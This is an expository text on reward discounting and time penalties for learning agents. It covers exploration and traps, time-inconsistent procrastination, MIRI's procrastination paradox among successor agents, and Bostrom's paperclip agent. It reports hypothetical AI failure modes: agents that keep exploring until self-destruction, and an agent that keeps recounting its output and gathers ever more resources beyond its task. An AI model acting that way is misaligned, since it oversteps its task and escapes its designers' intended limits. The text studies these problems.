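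Russo (2019), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, describes how, for arms with normally distributed rewards, the Gittins index approaches the γ-quantile of the agent's belief about the arm's average reward as γ approaches 1. The agent thinks the average has only a 1 − γ chance of exceeding this level. A very patient agent thus judges each arm by the highest average it could plausibly have, and gives up on an arm only when even that is too low.

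### The effective horizon

A patient agent has to look further ahead to calculate the index accurately. In Edwards's accuracy tests on the unknown arm before any pulls, looking 60 pulls ahead gives the index to within 0.0001 at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.99 the result is still wrong by 0.0007 after looking 400 pulls ahead.

The effective horizon measures how far ahead rewards still carry appreciable weight. Hutter defines it by adding up the discount weights of all future steps. If Γ(k) is the total weight of step k and everything after it, the effective horizon at step k is the smallest h for which

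Γ(k + h) ≤ ½ · Γ(k)

The horizon h is the smallest number of steps that contains at least half of the remaining discount weight. For a constant discount factor γ, h is ln 2 / ln(1/γ), rounded up. It is 3 steps for γ = 0.75, 7 for γ = 0.9 and 69 for γ = 0.99, and it stays the same however long the agent has been running. Hutter remarks that a horizon of 5 is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess, and that for any horizon there is a task that needs a longer one.

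He compares this geometric discount with several others:

| Discount | Weight of step k | Effective horizon | At step 10 | At step 100 | At step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime of 1,000 steps | 1, then 0 after the last step | Half the remaining life | 496 | 451 | 1 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.95 | 0.95^k | Constant | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Quadratic | 1/(k(k + 1)) | k | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Power, exponent 1.5 | 1/k^1.5 | About 3k | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
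| Near-harmonic | 1/(k · ln² k) | About k² | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

Under the last three discounts, the agent becomes more far-sighted with age. With quadratic weights, each step counts k/(k + 2) times as much as the one before it. This ratio is a third at step 1, 0.98 at step 100 and 0.998 at step 1,000, so the agent behaves as if its discount factor were rising towards 1. Each weight is tied to a step counted from the start of the agent's life, so ageing alone does not make the agent abandon its plans.

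Hutter finds power discounts somewhat appealing because the designer doesn't have to choose a time scale in advance. He adds that people seem to behave similarly, in that someone aged k usually doesn't plan more than about k years ahead.

A growing horizon also prevents the agent from permanently abandoning the better arm. An agent with quadratic weights may give up on the unknown arm after an early failure. It learns nothing more about that arm while it pulls the known one, but its horizon keeps growing until another try is worthwhile. Hutter reports that in bandit problems such an agent comes to perform as well as one that knew the arms from the start.

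### Environments in which anything may happen

A bandit is easy to explore because every arm stays available and every pull reveals something. In other environments, an action may have lasting effects, or a reward may appear only after a long sequence of particular actions. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) ask which agents eventually learn to act well in every environment that a computer program could simulate.

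The gap is the difference in value between the agent's policy and the best policy available from its current position, with values scaled so that receiving the maximum reward at every future step is worth 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap shrinks to zero in every environment, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap averaged over its lifetime so far does. A weakly optimal agent can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the share of its time they take up shrinks to zero.

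Hutter had conjectured that AIXI, an idealised agent he designed, was weakly asymptotically optimal. AIXI assigns an initial probability to every computable environment, revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule and maximises expected discounted reward. According to Lattimore and Hutter, Laurent Orseau disproved the conjecture in 2010, for AIXI and for every other Bayesian agent with fixed initial probabilities. The key step in his proof was to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring. From then on, the environment can offer something better without AIXI finding out.

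Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example with γ = 0.9. One action always pays 0.5. The other either never pays or pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to the second action never paying and 1/4 to it paying immediately. Trying it once and returning to the first action if it pays 0 is worth 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, which is better than the 0.5 from never trying it.

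Suppose the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it will ever pay is now only 1/103. Even if it would pay at the very next try whenever it pays at all, trying again would be worth at most

(102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103 = 0.455

This is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries again. If the second action starts to give reward at step 200, the agent will get half the reward it could from then on. In general, the agent tries again only if the probability that the action will ever give reward is at least (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), which is 1/11 for γ = 0.9 and 1/101 for γ = 0.99. After a failed try at step 100, even an agent with γ = 0.99 would stop trying the action.

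### Which agents can be asymptotically optimal

Lattimore and Hutter show that the difficulty extends beyond Bayesian agents. They first prove that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal, for any computable discount. For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent is in an environment where "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0. Three consecutive choices of "down" carry more than a quarter of the agent's remaining discount weight, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop choosing "down" three times in a row. A second environment could be identical up to that point, but then give a reward of 1 for "down" from the third consecutive choice onwards. The agent never makes that third choice, so it cannot tell the two environments apart. It gets at most 0.5, while always choosing "down" would be worth 0.9² = 0.81.

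Lattimore and Hutter also prove that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal. If a program can compute the agent's next action, there is a computable environment that gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other, so the agent never receives any reward. They doubt that this matters much in practice, because such an environment must be adversarial and about as complex as the agent.

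Their remaining results depend on the discount. Under a geometric discount, a weakly optimal policy exists, but no program can compute it. An agent following this policy assumes it is in the first environment on a list that fits everything it has observed. At step n, with probability 1/n, it begins a burst of random actions that lasts log n steps. Because the effective horizon is constant, the bursts eventually become long enough to reveal anything that matters to the agent. They are also rare, taking up on average about 95 of the first million steps if the logarithm is natural.

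Under the quadratic discount, no policy is weakly optimal, computable or not. At step t the agent's horizon is about t steps, so it cares about prizes that it can unlock only by choosing "down" at every step from t to 2t. If it keeps testing for such prizes, the tests take up a fixed share of its steps and its average gap never shrinks to zero. If it stops testing, it fails in an environment that contains one. The growing horizon prevents permanent mistakes in a bandit, where the agent learns something from a single pull, but it makes the general problem unsolvable because a discovery there can take as long as the horizon.

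The proof against strong optimality assumes a deterministic policy. An agent that chooses at random whether to explore can do so with probability 1/t at step t, so that exploration becomes ever rarer but never stops. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called Inq that explores at random. For every length m, Inq finds the m-step "expedition" that it expects to change its beliefs most. It takes the next action of an expedition with a probability proportional to the expected information, up to a limit of 1/(m²(m + 1)), which is 1/12 for two steps and 1/1,100 for ten. Inq decides again at every step whether to continue, because committing to long expeditions would repeatedly lose it a great deal of reward. When it is not exploring, it maximises expected discounted reward, as AIXI does.

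Inq's initial beliefs leave only a finite amount of information to gain, so its probability of exploring falls to zero. Yet it never rules out an expedition from which it could still learn something. Cohen and colleagues prove that if Inq's horizon is bounded, its value approaches the best possible value with probability 1 in every computable environment, including random ones. A geometric discount gives a bounded horizon, but a quadratic one doesn't.

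Two other agents achieve weak optimality in random environments. BayesExp explores whenever the expected information exceeds a threshold that falls over time. Thompson sampling draws an environment at random from the agent's current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again. The true environment keeps some probability, so the agent still draws it from time to time and learns what the best policy achieves there. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) adds that if the agent can always recover from its mistakes, the total reward that Thompson sampling loses compared with the best policy grows more slowly than the number of steps.

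### The danger of exploring enough

Many environments contain traps that an agent cannot escape, whatever it does. Asymptotic optimality does not penalise falling into one, because it compares the agent only with the best policy from its current position. Once the agent is trapped, every policy is equally good, so the agent counts as optimal.

Cohen and colleagues proved in 2020 that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent eventually brings about every event that remains within its reach, assuming that no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward for ever. Its own destruction is one such event, so with probability 1 the agent either destroys itself or permanently loses the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues call this loss incapacity, because an advanced agent that could no longer destroy itself would have lost much of its power to act. They also proved a slightly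 weaker result for weakly optimal agents.

The proof starts with a course of action that the agent has tried only a limited number of times. Some computable environment is consistent with everything the agent has seen so far, but would give maximal reward for ever if the agent tried that course of action once more. An agent that must do well in every computable environment cannot ignore this possibility, so it tries every computable course of action again and again in every situation that keeps recurring. If one of these courses of action has a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent survives 1,000 attempts with probability 0.37 and 10,000 attempts with probability 0.00005.

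One of the authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump, but he thought it unlikely that he could fly and never tried, so he might have been missing a great deal for the rest of his life.

On this view, an agent that stops exploring while it is still wrong may be making a smaller mistake than one that keeps exploring. Cohen and colleagues call it reasonable for AIXI to decide that further exploration is not worth the risk. But their theorem concerns the limit of infinite time and gives no date by which the agent must come to harm. Discounting also stops exploration because the expected gain comes too late, whether or not exploring is dangerous. The agent in the bandit gave up on a harmless arm for this reason, and it would have done the same if the arm had been the only way to discover a hazard.

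Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee maximises expected discounted reward most of the time, but sometimes lets the mentor choose the action, more often when it expects to learn more. With a bounded horizon, its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. In a simple simulated environment with traps and a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. This guarantee is weaker than optimality, because Mentee may never discover a good course of action that its mentor would not try. Mentee is also only as safe as its mentor, who must know enough to avoid the dangerous actions.

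## Whether the agent carries out its plan when the time comes

Under a time penalty, an agent's best plan may be to act at a particular step, but the agent may still not act when that step arrives. This happens if the agent always measures delay from the present moment and its ranking of the same plans changes as that moment moves forward. A time penalty is time-consistent if the plan that is best now is still best later, provided nothing unexpected happens. An agent that changes course because of a new observation is not inconsistent, since its policy already specified what to do after that observation.

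### A job that is always best done tomorrow

Suppose an agent can do a job on any day. The effort lowers its utility by 1 that day, and a prize raises it by 2.6 the next day. Never doing the job is worth 0. The agent applies the hyperbolic penalty 1/(1 + kT) with k = 1, where T is the number of days from today. Doing the job today is then worth −1 + 2.6/2 = 0.3, and doing it tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.6/3 = 0.367.

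| Day of the job | Hyperbolic, k = 1 | Exponential, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Tomorrow | 0.367 | 0.150 |
| In two days | 0.317 | 0.075 |
| In three days | 0.270 | 0.038 |

The hyperbolic agent plans to do the job tomorrow. The next day, it counts T from that day, gets the same column of numbers and again plans to do the job a day later. It never does the job and gets 0. An agent with exponential decay does the job today.

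Hutter's agent with the ever-rising reward never acted because no policy attained the upper bound. The hyperbolic agent has a best plan each day but abandons it the next. Postponing the job from today to tomorrow halves the weight of the effort but reduces the weight of the prize by only a third, so a short delay looks attractive. When the job is still far off, the same delay reduces both weights by about the same proportion.

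People show a similar reversal. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) cites evidence that many prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later would rather have $100 immediately than $110 the next day. A hyperbolic penalty with k = 0.2 per day reproduces both choices. At first, the larger sum is worth 15.3 and the smaller 14.3. Thirty days later, the larger is worth 91.7 and the smaller 100.

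Huang and Nguyen-Huu (2015), in *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience*, give the example of a smoker for whom quitting becomes about 65% harder with each unit of time. With k = 1, the discounted cost of quitting is 1 now, 0.82 one unit later and 0.91 two units later, so the smoker always plans to quit one unit later and never does. A smoker who never quits dies painfully, which costs as much as quitting would have at that point. Over a lifetime of ten units, that is about 148 times the cost of quitting at the start.

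Inconsistency can also make an agent act sooner than it planned. In another example from Huang and Nguyen-Huu, an agent can collect a prize equal to the current size of a randomly moving quantity. Its best plan at the start is to wait until the prize reaches √(1 + s), where s is the time elapsed, so after three units of time it intends to accept nothing less than 2. But at every moment the agent measures elapsed time from the present, so s is always 0 and the required prize is always 1. It therefore takes the prize as soon as it reaches 1, however long it has waited.

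### Why exponential decay avoids the problem

Let w(T) be the weight that an agent gives to a reward T steps away. At step s, it values a plan with rewards r(t) at

V(s) = Σ w(t − s) · r(t), summed over all steps t from s onwards

If w(T) = γ^T, this equals

V(s) = γ^(−s) · Σ γ^t · r(t)

The weights inside the sum no longer depend on s. The factor in front does, but it is positive and multiplies the value of every plan equally, so it cannot change their ranking. If one plan for the steps from s onwards was better than another when the agent looked ahead, it is still better at step s. The same holds for random rewards, because the factor can also be taken outside an expected value.

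Lattimore and Hutter credit the economist Robert Strotz with the converse, that exponential decay is the only consistent penalty whose weights depend solely on the delay from the present. For the agent to be consistent, the relative weight of two dates must stay the same as they approach. Today the agent compares the next two days using w(2)/w(1), and tomorrow it will compare the same two days using w(1)/w(0). These ratios must therefore be equal, and the same argument applies to every later pair of days, so each step of delay must multiply the weight by the same number, γ.

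A consistent agent can still delay forever. With γ = 0.9, an agent does best never to make a repair that earns no reward, but it plans this from the start and keeps to the plan.

### Weights tied to the calendar

An agent does not have to base its weights on the delay from the present. Lattimore and Hutter let the weights change with the agent's age. Write d(k, t) for the weight that the agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. They prove that the agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is some constant α(k) such that

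d(k, t) = α(k) · d(1, t) for every t from k onwards

A designer can choose any weights for steps 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the agent will be consistent as long as it keeps using them. The agent can also multiply all the weights by the same positive number and still be consistent, as an exponential agent does when it counts from the present.

Even a hyperbolic curve is therefore consistent if the agent always counts from the same date. In the job example, an agent that counts from day 0 plans to do the job on day 1, for a value of 0.367. On day 1 it still uses the day 0 weights, so it does the job, because doing it that day is still worth 0.367 and waiting until day 2 is still worth 0.317. Fixed deadlines, fixed lifetimes and the power discounts that make an agent more far-sighted with age are all consistent for the same reason. An agent that cares only about its reward at step 1,000 is also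 consistent, because the condition does not require the weights to be sensible.

A fixed moving horizon violates the condition. Under this rule, the agent gives a weight of 1 to each of the next H steps, including the present one, and 0 to everything after them. Each time the agent moves forward a step, the weight on one later step rises from 0 to 1. Lattimore and Hutter test the rule on a version of Hutter's example in which acting at step t gives a single reward of t/(t + 1). With H = 2, the agent at step 1 can get 1/2 by acting immediately or 2/3 by acting at step 2, so it waits. At step 2 it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. Because waiting looks better at every step, it never acts and gets nothing, while an agent with γ = 0.9 would act at step 3.

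The effective horizon of an agent with exponential decay also moves forward as time passes, but Hutter notes that this does not make the agent's plans inconsistent. Each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same proportion, so no reward jumps from 0 to full weight as it draws closer. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) attributes time inconsistency to bad planning, in which the agent wrongly predicts its own later actions. With H = 2, the agent waits at step 1 only because it wrongly expects to act at step 2.

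Small departures from consistency do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the value an agent loses, judged by its first list of weights, is at most about the sum of the changes in its weights from step to step. Rounding errors in γ therefore cannot cause a large loss. If a planner uses γ = 0.9 but ignores everything more than 100 steps ahead, and rewards are between 0 and 1, the theorem limits its loss to less than 0.001 out of a possible 9. But the changes can add up, and Lattimore and Hutter construct cases in which the loss almost reaches the theorem's limit.

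They also observe that game-playing programs often search a fixed number of moves ahead, yet seldom seem seriously inconsistent. They suggest that most strategic games do not offer a reward that keeps improving while the player waits.

### A simulated agent that kept postponing

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) looks for this behaviour in a simulation. The agent knows exactly how its environment works and plans ten steps ahead with Monte-Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of actions by sampling possible futures.

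At every step the agent could either take a small reward of 4 or make one of the six consecutive moves needed to reach a reward of 1,000. Taking the small reward sent it back to the beginning. Over 200 steps, an agent that always worked towards the large reward would collect 33,000, while one that always took the small reward collected 792.

Lamont and colleagues tried eleven values of the hyperbolic parameter κ, between 1.0 and 3.0. At κ = 1.8, the agent planned at every step to take the small reward once more and then make the six moves, but it never made the first move. It ended with a total reward of 792, 2.4% of what it could have had, and all 200 of its actions counted as inconsistent with the plan from the step before. None of the other ten values produced any inconsistent actions.

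The agents with exponential decay never departed from their plans in this way. They took the small reward for γ up to 0.4 and pursued the large one for γ of 0.6 and above. At 0.5 the agent switched erratically between the two, probably because the sampled values were too close to tell apart. An agent with a power discount took the small reward for about 100 steps, then began to collect the large one as its horizon grew. It earned 15,412 and took no inconsistent actions.

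The result at κ = 1.8 does not follow from the discount formula that Lamont and colleagues published. By that formula, setting off at once is worth about 101 over the ten steps and taking one small reward first is worth about 90, so the agent should have set off. A larger κ should also make an agent less far-sighted, but in the experiment the agents ignored the large reward when κ was 1.8 or lower and pursued it when κ was higher. The program may have calculated the discount differently, or the search may have produced inaccurate estimates of what each option was worth.

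The formula does predict endless postponement at other settings. With κ = 10 and the same ten-step view, setting off at once is worth 19.8, setting off after one small reward 20.5, and after two 18.5. The simulation shows only that one simple agent, with one planning method in one small environment, could intend at every step to do something and never do it.

### Commitment, foresight and deadlines

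Designers can avoid the problem by choosing a consistent penalty, but economists study people, whose preferences they cannot choose. Huang and Nguyen-Huu describe three kinds of agent that Strotz distinguished. A naive agent makes the best plan at each moment and assumes it will follow that plan. A pre-committed agent plans once and binds itself to the plan, for example by a contract. A sophisticated agent predicts how its preferences will change and chooses a plan it will later be willing to follow.

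Commitment gives the agent the outcome it prefers at the start. In the job example, an agent that can bind itself today to do the job tomorrow gets a value of 0.367. If it knows that it would otherwise keep postponing, its best alternative is to do the job today for 0.3, so it should give up as much as 0.067 in value to be able to commit. A naive agent would give up nothing, because it already expects to do the job tomorrow.

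To plan with foresight, an agent must treat its later selves as players in a game, each with its own preferences. Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which an agent can take a reward of 4 immediately, or take 1 and continue to a second step. There it can take 3 immediately, or take 1 followed by 3 at the third step. Its initial weights for the three steps are 2, 1 and 2, so it values taking the 4 at 8, continuing and then taking the 3 at 5, and continuing to the third step at 9. A naive agent continues, expecting 9. But at the second step, its weights for the second and third steps are 3 and 1, so it now values the immediate 3 at 9 and the alternative at 6. It takes the 3, which completes the course it originally valued at 5. A sophisticated agent foresees this and takes the 4 at the first step, which it values at 8.

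In the job example, doing the job in one or two days is better than doing it today, but doing it in three days is worse. A sophisticated agent therefore waits only if it expects to act within two days. Suppose it would act on days 2, 5, 8 and so on if the job were still undone. On days 0 and 1, it waits for day 2. On day 2, it knows that waiting would delay the job until day 5, so it acts. No later self has a reason to depart from this pattern, so the job gets done two days late at most.

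Game theorists call this kind of pattern a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Lattimore and Hutter prove that one exists for every set of changing weights, even with infinitely many steps, as long as rewards in the distant future have little enough weight. However, there may be more than one. In the job example, the agent could equally well act on days 0, 3 and 6, or on days 1, 4 and 7. With the two-step horizon, it could act at every odd step or every even one, and the reward at the first opportunity is 1/2 in one case and 2/3 in the other. The agent cannot work out which pattern its later selves will follow through foresight alone. Lattimore and Hutter see this as another reason to choose consistent weights.

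Huang and Nguyen-Huu propose a way to select an equilibrium. The agent starts from its present habits, works out its best response if its later selves keep them, and repeats the calculation with the improved policy. They show that under certain conditions this process settles on an equilibrium, which depends on the agent's initial habits.

Foresight can also be partial. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) models a person who is only partly aware of having a self-control problem and who chooses from several tasks. In the job example, an agent that knows it is inconsistent but underestimates by how much may still wrongly expect to act tomorrow, and so wait today.

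A deadline prevents endless delay even if the agent is naive. On the last permitted day, the agent in the job example can no longer choose tomorrow. Acting is worth 0.3 and never acting is worth 0, so it does the job. The deadline also settles which pattern a sophisticated agent follows. If the last day is day 5, the agent knows it will act then, so it would wait on days 3 and 4. It therefore does the job on day 2, because waiting would delay the job until day 5. A naive agent does the job on day 5.

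Putting off a task until its deadline can still greatly increase the effort it takes. *Procrastination with Variable Present Bias* (Gravin, Immorlica and colleagues, 2016) describes a student whose homework takes 1 unit of effort on the first day and twice as much with each day that passes, because the lecture fades from memory. The student multiplies any effort due today by a bias factor and leaves future effort unweighted. With a factor of 3, homework that takes 1 unit today feels like 3, while doing it tomorrow seems to take only 2. The student therefore postpones it every day until the deadline, when it takes 2 units of effort if the student had two days and 64 if the student had seven.

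Gravin and colleagues then let the bias vary. Each day it is 1 (no bias) with probability 1/3 and 3 with probability 2/3. The student does the homework on a day without bias. Without a deadline, the wait would be about three days on average, but the rare long delays add so much effort that the expected effort still grows exponentially with the time allowed, from about 10 for a seven-day deadline to about 8,400 for a thirty-day one.

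The harm is smaller if delay does not make the task harder. Gravin and colleagues prove that if the agent can never end up further from its goal than it was at the start, the ratio of its expected cost to the best plan's cost grows at most in proportion to the number of days. If the agent never loses any progress and its bias is sometimes absent, its expected cost is at most a fixed multiple of the best plan's cost.

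### Agents that trust their successors

The agents above have preferences that change over time, but the agents in the procrastination paradox all share the same goal and still never achieve it. There is an endless line of them, one for each step, and each can press a button. Every agent gets a utility of 1 if it or any later agent presses, and 0 otherwise.

Yudkowsky (2013) wrote up the paradox in *The Procrastination Paradox*, a short note on work by several researchers. *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (MIRI, 2013) lists it among the results of a workshop held that December by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the safety of advanced AI. The researchers wanted to understand how an AI system could build a successor and rely on the successor's reasoning. In their models, agents justify their actions by mathematical proof.

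Each agent follows the rule of pressing the button unless it can prove that a later agent will press it. This seems harmless, because a second press adds nothing. The agent at step n then reasons as follows:

1. The next agent follows the same rule, so either it will press the button or it will have a proof that some agent after it will.
2. If it presses the button, a later agent than the one at step n has pressed it.
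3. If it has a proof, then what it has proved is true, because its proofs are reliable. Again, a later agent presses the button.
4. A later agent therefore presses the button in either case, and the agent at step n does not need to.

Every agent can reason this way, so none presses the button and they all get 0. In the button problem without a penalty, an agent that broke ties in favour of waiting relied on being able to press later. Here each agent relies on a proof that another agent will press, and its conclusion is false.

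The faulty step is the third, where the agent assumes that its successor proves only true statements. A theory is a set of axioms and everything that follows from them. It is sound if everything it proves is true, and consistent if it never proves a contradiction. A sound theory must be consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory that includes ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove its own soundness either. The researchers therefore considered an endless series of different theories, T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, each of which proves that the next is sound.

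Yudkowsky reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about such series. If all the theories in the series extend Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers, then they all have only nonstandard models. A model is a structure in which the axioms are true, and a nonstandard model of arithmetic contains extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. The proof assumes that a formula of arithmetic can define the series, which is true of any series that a computer could list.

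In a nonstandard model, the statement "some agent presses the button" can be true because an agent presses it at one of the extra steps, which no ordinary agent ever reaches. The theories can therefore be free of contradiction, and the agents can all prove that someone will press the button, even though nobody does.

Another way to describe the fault is that the chain of trust has no base. Each agent's confidence depends on its successor's, and no agent has a reason to press that doesn't depend on a later agent. Suppose the first agent carries the number 1,000, each successor carries a number one lower, and agents trust only successors with lower numbers. The agent with the number 0 has nobody to trust, so it presses. All the earlier agents can now correctly prove that someone will press, but that happens only after 1,000 steps. As with a finite lifetime, giving the chain an end prevents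 endless delay but doesn't make the agents act promptly.

People can see immediately that somebody has to press the button, even in an infinite line of agents, but the agents' method of reasoning leads them to the opposite conclusion. A designer who wants to rely on that method has reason to understand why it fails, particularly if the AI system has no known last successor. This holds even though no real line of agents is infinite, which is why some readers doubt that the paradox matters.

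### Weaker forms of trust

*An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013) avoids the false conclusion by having each theory prove only that the next is consistent, not that it is sound. The theory T(n) consists of Peano arithmetic and the axiom that if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, then T(n + 1) is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, a mechanical check confirms for any particular n that n encodes no such proof, so T(n) can prove that T(n + 1) is consistent. Peano arithmetic cannot prove for every n at once that n encodes no such proof, so the earlier theorem does not rule out the series. If ZFC is consistent, the theories are also all sound.

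If a goal requires some condition to hold at every step, it is enough for the agent to trust that its successor's theory is consistent. Fallenstein's example is "do not destroy the world". If the successor proved that the world would never be destroyed, but it was destroyed at some step, a calculation up to that step would prove the opposite. The successor's theory would then contain a contradiction, which an agent that knows the theory is consistent can rule out.

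"Someone eventually presses the button" is a different kind of goal, because no finite calculation can refute it. Somebody might still press later, however long nobody has. With a deadline, the goal becomes "someone presses the button by step 100", which a calculation of the first 100 steps can refute if it is false. Trusting that a theory is consistent is therefore enough to trust its proof that the goal will be met. The agent at step 100 also can't leave the press to a later agent, so it must press if nobody else has.

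*Vingean Reflection*, a summary of open problems in this research, describes a design called Marcello's Waterfall, which procrastinates because it trusts its future self to achieve the goal. The paper lists two alternatives that avoid the paradox: a modified waterfall based on consistency, and parametric polymorphism, which uses the fact that an agent and its successor act at different steps. Parametric polymorphism only partly solves the wider problem of trusting successors.

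### Reflective oracles and continuous utility

The paradox also affects agents that use probabilities instead of proofs. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers whether a program's probability of giving a certain output is above a given value, even if the program consults the oracle itself. To avoid contradictions, it may answer at random when the probability exactly equals that value. An agent with such an oracle can predict other agents as complex as itself.

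Let b(n) be the probability, according to the oracle, that an agent presses the button at step n or later. The agent at step n must press if b(n + 1) is less than 1, and may press or not if it equals 1. Suppose b(n) were less than 1 for some n. Then b(n + 1) would also be less than 1, because it covers fewer chances to press. The agent at step n would therefore press, which would make b(n) equal to 1 and contradict the assumption. So b(n) must be 1 for every n.

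But this puts no limit on what the agents do. If nobody ever presses, the oracle can still give every b(n) the value 1, because each value only has to agree with the next. The same forecasts would also fit agents that press immediately. The oracle's definition does not favour the good case over the bad one.

One suggested remedy is to allow only continuous utility functions, in which sufficiently late actions have little effect. Precisely, if two courses of events agree for the first t steps, their utilities must differ by at most some amount that shrinks to zero as t grows. The goal "someone presses" fails this test, because pressing at step 1,000,001 and never pressing agree for a million steps but have utilities of 1 and 0. A discounted goal passes. With γ = 0.9, anything after the first 44 steps changes utility by less than 0.01. A goal with a fixed deadline also passes, since nothing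 after the deadline affects utility.

A discount solves the button problem because pressing now is worth 1, while waiting is worth at most γ, whatever the later agents do. The discount also rules out the false forecasts. Without one, agents can keep forecasting a value of 1 forever, even if nobody ever presses. A discount requires the forecast at any step where nobody presses to be γ times the forecast at the next step. If γ = 0.9 and nobody presses, a forecast of 0.5 would have to rise to 0.56, then 0.62, and so on, exceeding the maximum of 1 after seven steps. The only possible forecast if nobody ever presses is therefore 0.

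When waiting has a real benefit, discounting gives the chain of trust an endpoint it would otherwise lack, an agent that should act whatever its successors would do. In Hutter's first example, switching at cycle k gives a reward of (k − 1)/k. With γ = 0.9, waiting can never be worth more than 0.9, so an agent at cycle 11, with a reward of 0.909 available, should switch. The agent at cycle 10 can therefore predict what its successor would do, and so can the agents before it. Working backwards leads to a switch at cycle 4, the best cycle for that discount.

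Proving that continuity restores optimality in general would require showing two things. The first is that the oracle's utility forecasts match what the agents' actions would bring about, so that no false forecast can support itself as it does in the paradox. The button argument proves this for a single prize, but a general proof would have to cover environments with many rewards and random events, and every way the oracle might break ties.

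Continuity also prevents a line of agents from being stuck with a bad policy when each makes the best choice given what the others will do. Without continuity, this can happen. For example, suppose utility is 1 if the agents work at all but finitely many steps, and 0 otherwise. If every agent is idle, no single agent can improve the result by working, although they would get 1 if they all worked.

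Lattimore and Hutter prove something close to the second requirement. Under their assumptions about distant rewards, value is a continuous function of the policy, which guarantees that a best policy exists. If the weights are also time-consistent, every policy that none of the agent's later selves would want to change has the same value as the best one. But their agents calculate value from the true probabilities of the environment and the policy that will actually be followed. With a reflective oracle, that assumption must be justified separately, because the oracle's forecasts need only agree with one another.

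Continuity is sufficient for these arguments but not always necessary. A fixed penalty c per step makes endless delay infinitely bad, so utility is not continuous. An agent with the button should still press it at once, because waiting a step would incur the penalty c and could bring a prize of at most 1.

A more serious objection is that a continuous utility function may misstate what people value. It implies that a flourishing civilisation that lasts long enough before ending is almost as good as one that lasts forever. If γ is 0.999999 per year, the first 4.6 million years carry 99% of the total weight. Under the quadratic discount, the first 99 years carry that much. Someone who thinks extinction would be a great loss whenever it happened cannot accept any continuous utility function as a full description of what matters. The objection is much weaker for an agent with a limited task,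 such as answering a question or pressing a button, where little of value depends on the distant future.

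## Which event the penalty should time

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers an agent whose only goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. The agent can never be certain that it has succeeded, because its sensors or memory may be wrong. However small the doubt, counting again has a higher expected utility than stopping. The agent therefore keeps counting after it reaches a million, and may gather more and more resources to count with.

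The number of paperclips makes no difference. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's book, gives a version with ten. *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, an online discussion, quotes an earlier version with 32, in which Bostrom adds the condition that the agent has nothing better to do.

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) trace this behaviour to three assumptions. The agent maximises expected utility, never assigns zero probability to a possible event, and has a utility that depends only on whether it reaches its goal. They note that asking for exactly a thousand paperclips, instead of at least a thousand, removes the agent's reason to make spares but not its reason to recount.

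A time penalty changes the last assumption by making utility also depend on time. Whether it ends the checking depends on which event makes the penalty stop growing.

### Three clocks

The penalty can run until the agent achieves the goal, declares it achieved, or stops operating. Suppose a job takes ten steps, success is worth 1, and the agent loses 0.01 for each step until the penalty ends. A declaration counts as true if the agent achieves the goal at any time. The table compares four plans. A plus sign marks the tiny gain from checks that might still find a fault.

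| Plan | Clock stops at achievement | Clock stops at declaration | Clock stops when the agent halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the job, declare it done and halt, all by step 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Declare at once, then do the job and halt at step 10 | 0.90 | **1.00** | 0.90 |
| Do the job, declare at step 10, then check until step 60 | **0.90+** | 0.90+ | 0.40+ |
| Start a second machine and halt at step 2; the machine finishes and declares at step 12 | 0.88 | 0.88 | **0.98** |

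Most designers would want the first plan, but it isn't the best under any of the clocks.

### Timing the achievement

Let T be the step at which the million paperclips really exist, and let utility be γ^T. Suppose the agent believes that it finished at step 100, with a probability ε that it is mistaken. If it did finish, its utility is already γ^100 and nothing it does later can change that. If it didn't, its utility so far is 0, and correcting the fault at step t would be worth γ^t. A further check therefore adds up to

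ε · γ^t

to expected utility and takes nothing away. With ε = 0.000001 and γ = 0.9, a correction at step 101 adds only 0.000000000024, but halting adds nothing.

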